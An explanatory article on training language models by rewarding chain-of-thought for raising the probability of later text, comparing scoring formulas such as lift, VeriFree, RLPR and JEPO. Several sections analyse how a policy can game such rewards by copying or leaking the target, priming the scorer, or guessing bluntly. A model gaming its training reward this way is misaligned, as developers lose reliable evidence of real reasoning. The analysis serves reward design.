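# Rewarding chain-of-thought for predicting later text, and how such rewards are gamed

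## How a thought is rewarded for the text it helps predict

Language models, which are programs that have learned to predict text, often solve hard problems better when they first write out some reasoning. Since 2024, several research groups have trained this habit by rewarding reasoning that helps the model predict text. The model reads the beginning of an ordinary document and writes a short passage of reasoning. A program then measures how much more probable the passage makes the words that come next in the document, and training makes helpful passages more frequent. Because the document supplies the words to predict, the method works without a person or an answer key to check the reasoning. However, a passage can make the next words more probable without containing any reasoning worth learning, and training will still reinforce it.

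### Predicting text, and thinking first

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the string, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should go to "Paris". In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. They adjust its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that occur in the text. This is called next-token prediction. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) writes the objective of next-token prediction as the sum, over every position in a text, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token.

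The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A product of several hundred numbers below one is too small to work with comfortably, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum. Logarithms also measure ratios, so doubling a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as doubling it from 0.45 to 0.90. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each doubling adds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. Since no probability exceeds one, a log-probability is always zero or negative.

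*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) defines a chain-of-thought as the intermediate tokens a model writes before its final answer. The usual explanation of why it helps is that a model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out its work gives it somewhere to put partial results. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) note in *Quiet-STaR* that a model that already predicted text perfectly would gain nothing by thinking first. Thinking helps because real models are imperfect and some predictions are easier in several small steps than in one.

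### Why use ordinary text

Developers already train models to reason with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's behaviour and changes its parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In the most common version for reasoning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem and a program checks the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

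That needs problems with checkable answers, and there are not enough of them. According to *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026), the problems that qualify are mathematics whose answer a program can parse and code that comes with tests. Dataset builders typically discard proofs, medical diagnosis and most questions that call for a long answer. Tests can be hard to get even for code. In one dataset that Lu and colleagues used, an automatic pipeline could attach test cases to only 380,000 of about 1.66 million synthetic programming problems. *Golden Goose* also reports that problems stop being useful as a model trains on them. After a 1.5-billion-parameter model had trained at length on 136,000 checkable problems, only about a quarter still gave it any learning signal. On the rest, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so there was no better attempt to learn from. A stronger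 4-billion-parameter model stopped improving, or got worse, after about 300 training steps on the same recipe. *DE-Venus* (2026) cites the cost of verified labels as another bottleneck.

Ordinary text is plentiful, but it usually leaves out the reasoning behind it. A published proof skips steps its author worked through, and a textbook states a result without the pages of scratch work used to derive it. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that chains of thought are rarely available in raw training data, so a model cannot simply learn them by imitation.

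There is some evidence that recovering the reasoning missing from a text helps a model learn from it. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web text as the compressed result of a longer human thought process. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write the unstated background and steps between passages of a mathematical web corpus, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the expanded text. It solved 25.4 percent of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7 percent for the same model trained on the raw text. Some of that gain probably comes from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge and tidier prose, since a model trained on step-by-step paraphrases reached 19.4 percent. The remaining six points are a better estimate of what the inferred thoughts contributed.

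Rewarding thoughts for prediction is a way to get such reasoning without a stronger model to write it. The model generates its own thoughts and is rewarded for those that help it predict the real text. Zelikman and colleagues took a similar approach with web text. Dong and colleagues used competition mathematics problems with their written solutions, and Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used academic papers, mathematics textbooks, web pages and collections of worked reasoning. Each group used its own scoring rule.

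Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, points out that extended reasoning helps little in predicting most tokens. Past a certain level, a model predicts the typical token better by modelling surface detail, such as which synonym an author prefers or which notation a field uses. A reward for predicting text therefore largely rewards things that nobody would call reasoning, unless the designer carefully chooses which parts of the text to score.

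### The lift

The context, X, is the text before the thought. The thought, Z, is the chain-of-thought that the model writes after reading X. The target, Y, also called the continuation, is the real text that follows X. The policy is the model that writes Z and is trained with the reward. The scorer is the model that assigns a probability to Y.

Policy and scorer can be one network. In RLP the same network writes the thought and then scores the next token with the thought in front of it, while a slowly updated copy of the network supplies the score without a thought. They can also be separate. Ranard had commercial models such as GPT-5.5 forecast the rest of an equation in a physics or mathematics paper, and had other models, one of them the much smaller Qwen3-8B, score the true ending. (That work measures forecasts and trains no policy on the score.)

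The lift is the target's log-probability with the thought minus its log-probability without it:

$$\text{lift} = \log p(Y \mid X, Z) - \log p(Y \mid X)$$

The second term, the no-thought baseline, keeps a thought from getting credit for text that is easy to predict anyway. The lift is positive if the thought made the real continuation more probable and negative if it made it less probable. Ranard divides the lift by the number of tokens in Y so that long and short targets are comparable. RLP applies the formula to one token at a time.

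Suppose the context is "17 × 24 =" and the target is "408". Without a thought, the scorer gives "408" a probability of 0.02; it has a rough idea of the size of the answer and spreads its bets over many numbers. Now the policy writes a thought that splits the product into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and adds them. With this thought in front of it, the scorer gives "408" a probability of 0.90. The probability has grown by a factor of 45, so the lift is ln 45, about 3.8 nats. (The numbers are invented for illustration. The most that any thought could earn here is −ln 0.02, about 3.9 nats, since the probability cannot pass one.)

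The program computes this by putting the true target after the context and the thought, then reading off the probabilities that the scorer gives to the target's tokens. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that a single pass of the network over the target is enough. The method is appealing in practice because the same calculation works for "408", the next line of a proof, or a paragraph of a novel, for which no checker exists.

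### From a score to a changed model

The policy gradient uses the lifts to update the model. In the simplest version, the policy writes several thoughts for the same context, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the thoughts differ. The scorer gives each thought a lift. The training program subtracts the group's average, which here is 0.6 nats, and the remainder determines how the update changes that thought's probability.

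| Thought written after "17 × 24 =" | Probability of "408" | Lift (nats) | Lift minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 0.90 | 3.8 | +3.2 |
| A rough estimate, a little over 400 | 0.10 | 1.6 | +1.0 |
| General remarks on multiplication | 0.02 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| A slip in the addition, ending at 418 | 0.001 | −3.0 | −3.6 |

For each thought the policy has written, the update moves the parameters in the direction that makes the policy more likely to write it again, by an amount proportional to the number in the last column. If that number is negative, the parameters move in the opposite direction. In symbols, each thought contributes A · ∇ log π(Z | X), where π(Z | X) is the probability that the policy writes Z after X and A is the number in the last column. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also multiply A by G/(G − 1) for a group of G thoughts, to correct for including each thought's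 own lift in the average. After thousands of such steps on different contexts, the policy should write careful multiplication more often and idle remarks less often.

Each thought is scored relative to the others in its group, so a worthless thought can become more likely just by scoring better than the rest. On their project page, Hatamizadeh and colleagues work through a made-up case in which all four thoughts hurt prediction, with lifts of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. Each thought starts with a probability of 0.25. After one idealised update the probabilities are 0.21, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.29, so the least harmful thought has become more likely. They argue that this is sound, and on average it is, because the expected lift rises from −0.55 to about −0.53 and the policy improves by shifting probability towards the best available thought.

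### What the lift leaves out

The procedure uses one number per thought, the lift, and the central difficulty is that the lift depends only on two probabilities. Instead of the worked multiplication, a policy could write "The answer is 408" without ever seeing the target, from memory or by a lucky guess. If the scorer again gives "408" a probability of 0.90, the lift is again 3.8 nats, and the update strengthens both thoughts equally. But a developer who wants a model that can multiply has little use for the thought that only states the answer.

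Looking for the target inside the thought doesn't help much either, because good reasoning often ends by naming it. The honest calculation also ends in 408. The example thought on the RLP project page, for a sentence about how plants make food, goes from the fact that the process runs on energy from the sun to the prediction that the next token is most likely "sunlight", which is correct.

Rewards based on checked answers have the same limitation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) is about models that reach correct answers on science benchmarks by guessing and verifying. It notes that a final-answer reward does not distinguish correct answers the model derived from those it found by search. It conjectures that this kind of training is linked to the shortcuts, but no controlled training run yet supports this.

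This problem is called reward gaming, or reward hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a definition from Skalse and colleagues, which distinguishes the proxy reward used in training from the true reward, which expresses what the developers want and which they often cannot compute. A policy games the reward when it raises the proxy by exploiting loopholes and does poorly on the true reward as a result. Here the proxy is the lift. The true reward is harder to define, but it would favor something like reasoning that leads from the context to the target by steps that would also work elsewhere. Gaming does not imply intention on the model's part, since the policy gradient amplifies whatever scored above average, including tricks.

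Three kinds of gaming matter most for this reward. In copying, the thought states the target, or a guess at it, instead of working towards it, as in "The answer is 408". In leakage, information about the particular target reaches the thought by a route other than inference from the context, such as a faulty prompt that shows the policy the answer key. In priming, the thought raises the target's probability by changing the scorer's general behaviour, without saying anything specific about the target. For example, "a bare whole number follows" makes 408 more probable, along with 407 and 409.

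Models write differently when they can see the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning written with and without the answer in view. With the answer visible, the model stated it within the first fifth of its reasoning in 45 to 49 percent of cases, against about 36 percent without. A model then trained on the answer-aware reasoning scored lower on new problems and wrote at greater length without reaching a conclusion. That training used imitation rather than lift, so the result shows how well leaked thoughts work as training data, but not how readily a reward would produce them. Ruan and colleagues also let GPT-4o-mini see the later text when it wrote the missing thoughts. This is legitimate for producing training data, but a prediction reward given to thoughts written this way would reward leakage.

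Honest reasoning can produce a large lift, so the size of the lift is not enough to identify cheating. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) does roughly use size this way in a neighbouring setting, where one model rewrites a question so that a second model can answer it better. A third model measures the perplexity of the correct answer before and after the rewriting. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a fall in perplexity is a positive lift. If the fall is too large, the rewriter receives a penalty for having slipped the answer in. The rule makes sense there because a rewritten question should not contain the answer. A thought is supposed to reach the answer, so an honest multiplication can produce a lift of 3.8 nats, which would look suspicious in a rewritten question.

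## What properties the reward should have

The lift is one of many ways to turn a scorer's probabilities into a reward. A designer could reward the probability instead of its logarithm, average over the target's tokens instead of summing, or count only some tokens. Each choice makes different thoughts more common. *On Reward Functions for Self-Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Supervised Datasets (Abridged Version)* (Foster, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines which reward suits a model that learns to reason during general pretraining.

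### Reasoning Advantage

Foster and colleagues hoped that training on ordinary text would let developers improve a model's reasoning just by using more computing power. They call this approach compute-only scaling.

In experiments comparing different reward functions, the choice of function affected both what reasoning the model learned and where in a text reasoning earned a reward. Reasoning Advantage (RA) is a reward designed using these findings. In reinforcement learning, an advantage is the amount by which an action does better than some baseline.

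Foster and colleagues report that RA helps a model improve its own reasoning on free-form question answering, where the answers are unstructured and hard to verify. This task is easier than predicting ordinary text in one respect, because a question gives the thought something definite to work towards. The researchers don't claim the same success on general text. They optimised RA there with offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed collection of thoughts rather than new ones written by the policy as it changes. They concluded that future work needs more powerful optimisation algorithms, potentially more online ones that explore the possible thoughts better. The other workshop version, *On Reward Functions For Self-Improving General-Purpose Reasoning*, makes the same recommendation.

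Their explanation is plausible. If few thoughts help with ordinary text, a fixed collection will contain few good examples, and the policy cannot build on them by trying variations. But a reward that mostly favors surface detail could produce the same disappointing result under any algorithm. In later work, Dong and colleagues train online, with the current policy writing a fresh group of thoughts for each context.

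*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* compares reinforcement learning on predicting the next chunk of text with a form of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate text directly. After both models were trained further on problems with checkable answers, the fine-tuned one reached a clearly higher maximum accuracy, and its initial training had used less than a sixtieth of the computing power. Higher accuracy before this further training did not necessarily mean higher accuracy after it, so a reward that looks good when a developer tests the model straight away can still be a poor choice for the whole training process.

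The reward should favour useful reasoning, and do so in the right places. Both requirements follow from what Foster and colleagues studied. Later work suggests that scores should also be comparable across passages, not be decided by a few tokens, and stay informative as the model improves, and that a thought should earn no reward for restating the context or the target.

### Useful thoughts and irrelevant ones

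After "17 × 24 =", a thought that works out the product should get a higher reward than one that says multiplication is an operation on two numbers. The lift can fail to distinguish these thoughts in two ways.

The scorer's predictions may not depend on the thought. *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that language models can answer questions similarly even after someone has changed their chain-of-thought. If a scorer can already work out the target from the context, a sound derivation will earn nearly the same reward as an irrelevant remark. To address this, the paper trains a model to write thoughts that are enough to predict the later text without any other context.

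The opposite failure occurs when an irrelevant thought raises the score. Ranard gives a toy example in which the target is the algebraic sum X + A + B (the letters are ordinary variables). The scorer, Qwen3-8B, normally reads a forecast of the equation, then the start of the same equation again, and then assigns probabilities to the real ending. When it instead read only the sentence "Here are some equations involving some sums" before the equation, the average log-probability per token was 1.36 nats higher than with an empty forecast, although the sentence doesn't indicate which symbols come next. A forecast of X + Y, which gets the first symbol and the plus sign right, gained only 0.07 nats. An unmodified lift would therefore give the remark a higher reward than the partly correct forecast. Some of the remark's gain may come from the layout, because with an empty forecast the scorer reads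 an equation that breaks off and starts again.

### Where in a text reasoning should earn a reward

A thought can add little lift on words that are already easy to predict. If the scorer gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 without the thought, the thought can add at most about 0.02 nats, so the reward needs no separate rule to discount such words.

Arbitrary words are harder to predict, and guessing one can lower the reward on average. Suppose an author is about to call a result "striking", and the scorer gives a probability of 0.1 to each of ten adjectives that would fit equally well. A thought that guesses "striking" might raise its probability to 0.8 and leave about 0.022 for each of the others. The guess gains 2.1 nats if it is right and loses 1.5 if it is wrong. It is right only one time in ten, so it loses about 1.1 nats on average.

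This is a general property of the logarithm. Let q be the true distribution of continuations after the context. For any thought written without access to the target, the average lift is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lift}] = D\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid X)\big) - D\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid X, Z)\big)$$

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a prediction is from q and is zero only if they match. A thought can earn a positive average lift only by correcting an error in the no-thought prediction. If the scorer already knows how often authors choose each adjective, there is nothing to correct.

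Many of a scorer's errors concern surface detail, such as an author's fondness for "striking", and a thought that corrects them earns a real reward without any reasoning. Ranard's results give a rough idea of how much of the reward can be earned this way. Ranard cut each equation at an operator or relation sign near its middle and had a model forecast the remaining 50 to 400 characters, choosing this task because reasoning should help with it. Forecasts from GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off beat a control, in which the scorer read more of the paper instead of a forecast, by 0.166 nats per token. With reasoning at its highest setting, which used about 4,800 hidden reasoning tokens on average, the advantage was 0.201, so more than four-fifths of the gain was available without extended reasoning.

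A designer can look for text where reasoning helps prediction more. When Ranard kept only the fifth of equations that GPT-5.5 predicted worst without reasoning, the gap between its high and low reasoning settings grew from 0.010 to 0.018 nats per token. The second figure has a large uncertainty, about 0.008. Ranard noticed the pattern only after collecting half the data, but it also held across the full set.

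The length of the target also matters. Ranard argues that a very short target makes the reward nearly random, because a model can reason correctly and still predict a different valid token. A very long target allows so many acceptable continuations that matching the real one is mostly luck. In a separate test on passages of prose and mathematics, the forecasts helped most near the beginning of the target, and the average gain shrank as the scorer covered more of it.

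*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) uses a reward that automatically gives more weight to the tokens in a reference answer that reflect the influence of the model's reasoning. According to Ranard, the method identifies these tokens by how much each one's probability varies between thoughts sampled for the same problem. In the answer "so the product is 408", the probability of "408" would vary a great deal and the probability of "the" hardly at all. The method outperformed strong baselines on revising paragraphs and answering financial questions. But variation is only a rough sign of reasoning. If the model happens to guess "striking" in one thought and not in the others, the probability of that word will vary as well.

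A developer can let the policy choose where to write thoughts, instead of choosing where to reward them. In *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026), a model can pause to think at any point while writing a program. On LeetCode problems it used an average of 283 thinking tokens before starting and 23 more along the way, while a model trained to think only at the start used 441. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning made the pauses more targeted, not just longer. But the original model never paused to think, so it first had to learn to do so by imitation. The places where thinking helps are probably also harder to recognise in ordinary text than in code.

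### Comparing scores across passages

Summing the lift over tokens favours thoughts that slightly improve the prediction of a long target. For example, if the thought "this author writes formal British English" raises the log-probability of every token in a 500-token passage by 0.01 nats, its total lift is 5 nats, more than the 3.8 nats from the worked multiplication for "408".

Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the ranking. The remark about British English then scores 0.01 nats per token and the multiplication scores 3.8, if "408" is a single token. But if the same multiplication helped predict only one number in a 500-token passage, its lift per token would be less than 0.01, and the reward would treat it as roughly equal to the remark.

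Comparing reward scores is safest when the context and target stay the same. *GeneralThinker* (2026) rewards reasoning by the log-probability of a known answer, and treats a higher score as a sign of better reasoning when the input and answer are fixed. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every reasoning chain sampled for a question on the same answer and divides each score by the answer's length.

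Group training, in which several thoughts compete on one passage, builds in this restriction. It also has a less obvious effect. Every thought in a group has the same no-thought baseline, so subtracting the group's average lift removes the baseline completely:

$$\text{lift}_i - \overline{\text{lift}} = \log p(Y \mid X, Z_i) - \overline{\log p(Y \mid X, Z)}$$

The update is the same whether or not the designer subtracted a baseline beforehand. The baseline still shows whether thinking helped at all.

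Passages can still have unequal influence on training. If the lifts for one passage span 10 nats and those for another span 0.1, the first passage will move the parameters much further. That is desirable if the wide range reflects differences in reasoning quality, but undesirable if it reflects a long target or a few improbable tokens.

### When a few tokens decide the score

Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so one very improbable token can outweigh many good predictions. Ranard found that this happened often with equations. When a forecast matched the real equation for several tokens, the scorer assigned a high probability to the match continuing. The first token that differed then received a much lower log-probability than it would have without the forecast, even if the two equations were mathematically equivalent.

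Ranard's remedy is to count any token's log-probability below −2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.14, as exactly −2. The toy sum shows the effect:

| Text given to the scorer before the target X + A + B | Gain per token, unclipped (nats) | Gain per token, clipped at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact forecast, X + A + B | 3.30 | 1.53 |
| Reordered forecast, X + B + A | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| Partly wrong forecast, X + Y | 0.07 | 0.64 |
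| General sentence about sums | 1.36 | 0.44 |

The gains are relative to an empty forecast. With clipping, the partly wrong forecast again scores higher than the general sentence, which still gets some reward. On the full set of 1,363 equations, clipping also reversed the result for GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model tested. Its forecasts scored 0.05 to 0.09 nats per token below the control without clipping, which made them appear harmful, and 0.08 to 0.11 above it with clipping.

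But clipping weakens the protection against guessing. In the example of the ten adjectives, the scorer's original probability of 0.1 for the real word already counts as −2. Guessing "striking" still gains about 1.8 nats when it is right. When it is wrong, the real word's log-probability falls from −2.3 to −3.8, but both count as −2, so the score does not change. A blind guess therefore gains about 0.18 nats on average, where without clipping it would lose 1.1. This risk is inferred from the arithmetic and is not an observed behaviour, but a designer who uses the clipped score as a reward still needs a further check on guessing.

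*Direct Reasoning Optimization* takes the opposite approach by giving a few important tokens more weight. The two approaches are compatible only if the method for choosing those tokens distinguishes the result of a calculation from an arbitrary choice of wording.

### A model that keeps improving

Suppose a developer records the no-thought baseline before training, when the scorer gives "408" a probability of 0.02. After some training, the model has memorised the product and gives "408" a probability of 0.90 without thinking. Measured against the old baseline, the thought "let me think about this" gets a reward of 3.8 nats even though it doesn't improve the prediction.

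Hatamizadeh and colleagues compute the baseline with a slowly updated copy of the model, which avoids most of this problem because the copy improves as the model does, after a delay. An outdated baseline cancels out of the update in group training, but it would still mislead a developer who kept only the thoughts with positive lift or used the average lift to judge whether thinking was worthwhile.

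Even with a current baseline, the differences between thoughts' scores can shrink. In Ranard's test, GPT-5.5's forecasts came within 0.1 nats per token of the maximum score on 16 percent of equations, so even a much better model could gain little on those. Small differences are also unreliable on individual targets. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, GPT-5.5's high reasoning setting scored slightly better on average than its medium setting but beat it on only 39 percent of equations. Training compares thoughts on individual targets, so it would have to average over a great many targets to detect an improvement of that size. Some algorithms also divide each group's scores by their spread, which can turn trivial differences between nearly perfect thoughts into large updates. Ranard's procedure can at least generate new targets from new papers when the old targets become too easy.

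### Restating the context or the target

A thought that repeats "we need to find 17 × 24" gives the scorer no new information if the scorer can see the question. But when the policy sees more than the scorer, repeating that extra context can raise the score without predicting anything. Ranard's forecasters read 10,000 characters of the paper before the equation, while the scorer read only the forecast and the beginning of the equation. On a subset of 731 equations, replacing an empty forecast with a short stretch of the preceding paper raised the score by 0.096 nats per token, while GPT-5.5's forecasts raised it by 0.298. Copying earlier text could therefore produce about a third of GPT-5.5's gain, which is why Ranard measures forecasts against this control and stronger ones.

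A blanket penalty for repetition would be a mistake, though, because the real continuation often repeats earlier text, and a good forecast has to repeat it too. Ranard removed 17 candidate equations whose endings appeared word for word in the preceding text but kept those with partial matches, since expressions routinely recur in technical papers.

The requirements conflict when a thought contains the target itself. A reward for making the target likely must give a high score to a thought that correctly predicts it, and a correct explicit prediction is the same string as a copy. When Ranard replaced the forecast with the true ending of the equation, the gain over an empty forecast was 0.569 nats per token, almost twice the gain from GPT-5.5's forecasts. A model that derived the ending perfectly would earn the same score. No formula that depends only on the context, the thought and the target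 can distinguish derivation from copying, because all three are identical in both cases.

Ranard's design avoids the conflict by treating the scored text as a forecast, which is supposed to state what comes next, so explicit predictions are legitimate. The forecaster reasons privately first, and the scorer never sees that reasoning. If a developer used the score for training, the reward would affect the private reasoning only through the forecasts it produced. However, the design does not check how the model arrived at its predictions.

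*GeneralThinker* gives no reward for the model's own boxed final answer. It keeps only the reasoning before the box, puts the correct answer in the box and measures that answer's log-probability. A sentence just before the box that states the answer can still earn reward. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* divides the reasoning into marked steps and measures the correct answer's log-probability after each one. For the multiplication, the score might rise after 340, after 68 and again after the addition, while a thought that opens with "the answer is 408" would get the whole increase in its first step. This pattern would be useful but inconclusive evidence, because an honest derivation can also get most of its increase in one step if it depends on a single insight, and a policy that already knew the answer could reveal it gradually.

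## How the scoring formula changes what is learned

The Reasoning Advantage experiments showed that the choice of reward affects what a model learns, and later work on question answering shows how. In that work, the context is a question and the target is a reference answer from a dataset. The scoring formulas mostly give the same result on whether a thought helped, but differ in how much they say it helped. This difference is enough to make one model hedge where another guesses, or to make a model almost stop writing thoughts.

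### The formulas

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, drop the logarithm and reward the probability of the whole reference answer. Their method, VeriFree, follows from the usual reward for checked answers. Suppose the policy writes an answer after its thought, and a program gives it 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 if it doesn't. For a given thought, the average reward over all the answers Y′ that the policy might write is

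$$\sum_{Y'} p(Y' \mid X, Z)\,\mathbf{1}[Y' = Y] = p(Y \mid X, Z)$$

VeriFree computes this average directly, so the luck of which answer the policy happens to write no longer adds noise to the training.

The two rewards match only if a single string counts as correct. If the reference is "8/5", a good checker would also accept "1.6", but VeriFree gives no credit for it. Zhou and colleagues found that adding alternative correct forms to a mathematics dataset improved results slightly. They also kept only the questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, which left about 61,000. VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, from 59.8 to 67.2 percent. The score rose to 65.9 percent when a separate model checked the answers instead.

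The limit on length hides a weakness of the formula. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so one improbable token can make the score very low. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. The paper's ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, suggests how much this matters. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the average scored 55.4 percent on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems. It scored 33.5 percent when the reward was the likelihood of the whole answer, which was below its 41.4 percent before any training.

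An average has the opposite weakness, because easy tokens can dominate it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, argue that an average can reward trivial or empty thoughts that don't help the model predict the difficult tokens. They try the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which falls close to zero if any one probability is near zero. They also try weighted sums that give more weight to tokens the model predicts badly without a thought. In ordinary text, such weights would also favour arbitrary word choices, as the weights in *Direct Reasoning Optimization* can.

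Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe another variant, NOVER, as using a geometric mean of per-token perplexities, which is the reciprocal of the geometric-mean probability. If lower perplexity earns more reward, NOVER ranks thoughts for a given target in the same order as the average log-probability does, but the gaps between their rewards differ.

The table applies these formulas to an example from RLPR. The target has three tokens, and c_j is the probability the scorer gives token j. The probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after thought A, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after thought B.

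| Reward | Formula | Thought A | Thought B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | $\sum_j \log c_j$ | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \log c_j$ | −1.69 | −1.15 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | $\prod_j c_j$ | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_j c_j$ | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Geometric mean (Native Reasoning Models) | $\left(\prod_j c_j\right)^{1/T}$ | 0.185 | 0.316 |
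| Perplexity, lower is better (NOVER) | $\left(\prod_j c_j\right)^{-1/T}$ | 5.41 | 3.17 |

VeriFree's reward is five times as high for thought B, while RLPR's barely changes. If the reward is the average token probability, raising the first token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 adds as much to the reward as raising the second's from 0.70 to 0.74. If the reward is the log-probability, the first change adds about 29 times as much as the second.

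JEPO, a method that Tang and colleagues published in 2025, scores a whole group of G thoughts together:

$$\log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} p(Y \mid X, Z_i)$$

The group's score is the "log-mean-exp" of the thoughts' log-probabilities, which means it averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. It uses this order because a policy that samples a thought at random and then answers gives the target a probability equal to the average over its thoughts. Averaging the separate log-probabilities would underestimate the logarithm of that probability. Each thought gets credit for the difference between the group's score and the score of the other G − 1 thoughts.

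### Hedging and guessing

Suppose that in news reports, the next word after "the share price" is "rose" 60 percent of the time and "fell" 40 percent of the time, and the context doesn't show which it will be. Without a thought, the scorer gives each word a probability of 50 percent. With the blunt thought "the next word is 'rose'", it gives "rose" 95 percent and "fell" 5 percent. With the careful thought "a rise is somewhat more likely", it gives "rose" 60 percent and "fell" 40 percent.

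| Average reward over many reports | No thought (50/50) | Blunt thought (95/5) | Careful thought (60/40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.693 | −1.229 | −0.673 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity, lower is better | 2.00 | 8.63 | 2.00 |

The blunt thought scores worst of the three under log-probability and best under probability. If the scorer gives "rose" a probability r, the average probability of the real word is 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r), or 0.4 + 0.2r. This increases with r, so more confidence in the more likely word always raises the average reward. The average log-probability instead peaks at r = 0.6, the true frequency of "rose".

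VeriFree's reward therefore encourages blunt guessing, as do the average token probability and the weighted sums, which also increase linearly with each token's probability. Log-probability and its per-token average discourage blunt guessing.

The geometric mean falls between them, at a point that depends on the target's length. For a single token, it equals the probability. If both continuations have a second token that the scorer already predicts with certainty, the blunt thought scores 0.674, no thought scores 0.707, and the careful thought scores 0.718. The best value of r is then about 0.69. With ten tokens it is about 0.61, so long targets remove most of the incentive to exaggerate.

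A reward that fell in proportion to perplexity would severely penalize the blunt thought, but on average it would not reward the careful thought for correcting the odds.

JEPO can reward blunt thoughts while still favouring a policy that hedges overall. If 60 percent of the thoughts in a large group flatly name "rose" and 40 percent "fell", the two words get average probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41. The group's expected score is then −0.673, the same to three decimals as if every thought had conveyed the true odds. With ordinary log-probability rewards, the same thoughts would average −1.46.

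Whether guessing is a fault depends on the developer's goal. On a test with one right answer and no penalty for mistakes, naming the likelier option is the best strategy. When the goal is to predict text, the developer needs accurate probabilities, and the blunt thought that names one option makes them less accurate.

### A comparison on short and long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards in the same training setup, using two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Two of their four datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short answers that a program can check. The other two, NuminaProof and Alpaca (about 50,000 training examples each), have long answers that no program can check. NuminaProof contains theorems and proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long responses.

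They compared the rewards with two standard methods, reinforcement learning with checked answers and supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers without a chain of thought.

The next table shows the results on short answers, with 32 thoughts per question. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the perplexity of the reference answer. The model generated answers by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step.

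| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 / 67.3 | 21.2 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 137.3 | 14.0 / 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning, no thought | 14.4 / 2.6 | 18.3 / 2.0 | 9.9 / 2.7 | 11.5 / 2.1 |
| Checked answers | 42.7 / 13.9 | 55.9 / 8.3 | 28.6 / 16.9 | 38.3 / 34.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 / 7.1 | 56.5 / 5.9 | 31.8 / 10.3 | 38.7 / 15.3 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 / 3.0 | 57.4 / 2.0 | 30.8 / 3.7 | 39.2 / 2.3 |
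| Log-probability | 43.3 / 2.2 | 56.8 / 1.6 | 32.4 / 2.3 | 37.9 / 1.8 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7 / 2.3 | 56.1 / 1.6 | 32.2 / 2.3 | 38.1 / 2.0 |

Models trained with the different rewards answered correctly about equally often. The paper concludes that, with groups of this size, every variant beat rewarding checked answers. Qwen on DeepScaleR is an exception, since both log-probability rewards scored slightly lower there, but the gap is much smaller than the variation between the two training runs behind each figure.

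The perplexities differ far more. On the same pairing, training with checked answers or with probability rewards made the model's perplexity worse than before training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that a probability reward is nearly the same whether the model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.01 or almost zero. A log-probability reward differs greatly between the two, so the model learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. Log-probability training also reached a lower perplexity than fine-tuning without thoughts in all four cases, which is direct evidence that the thoughts helped prediction.

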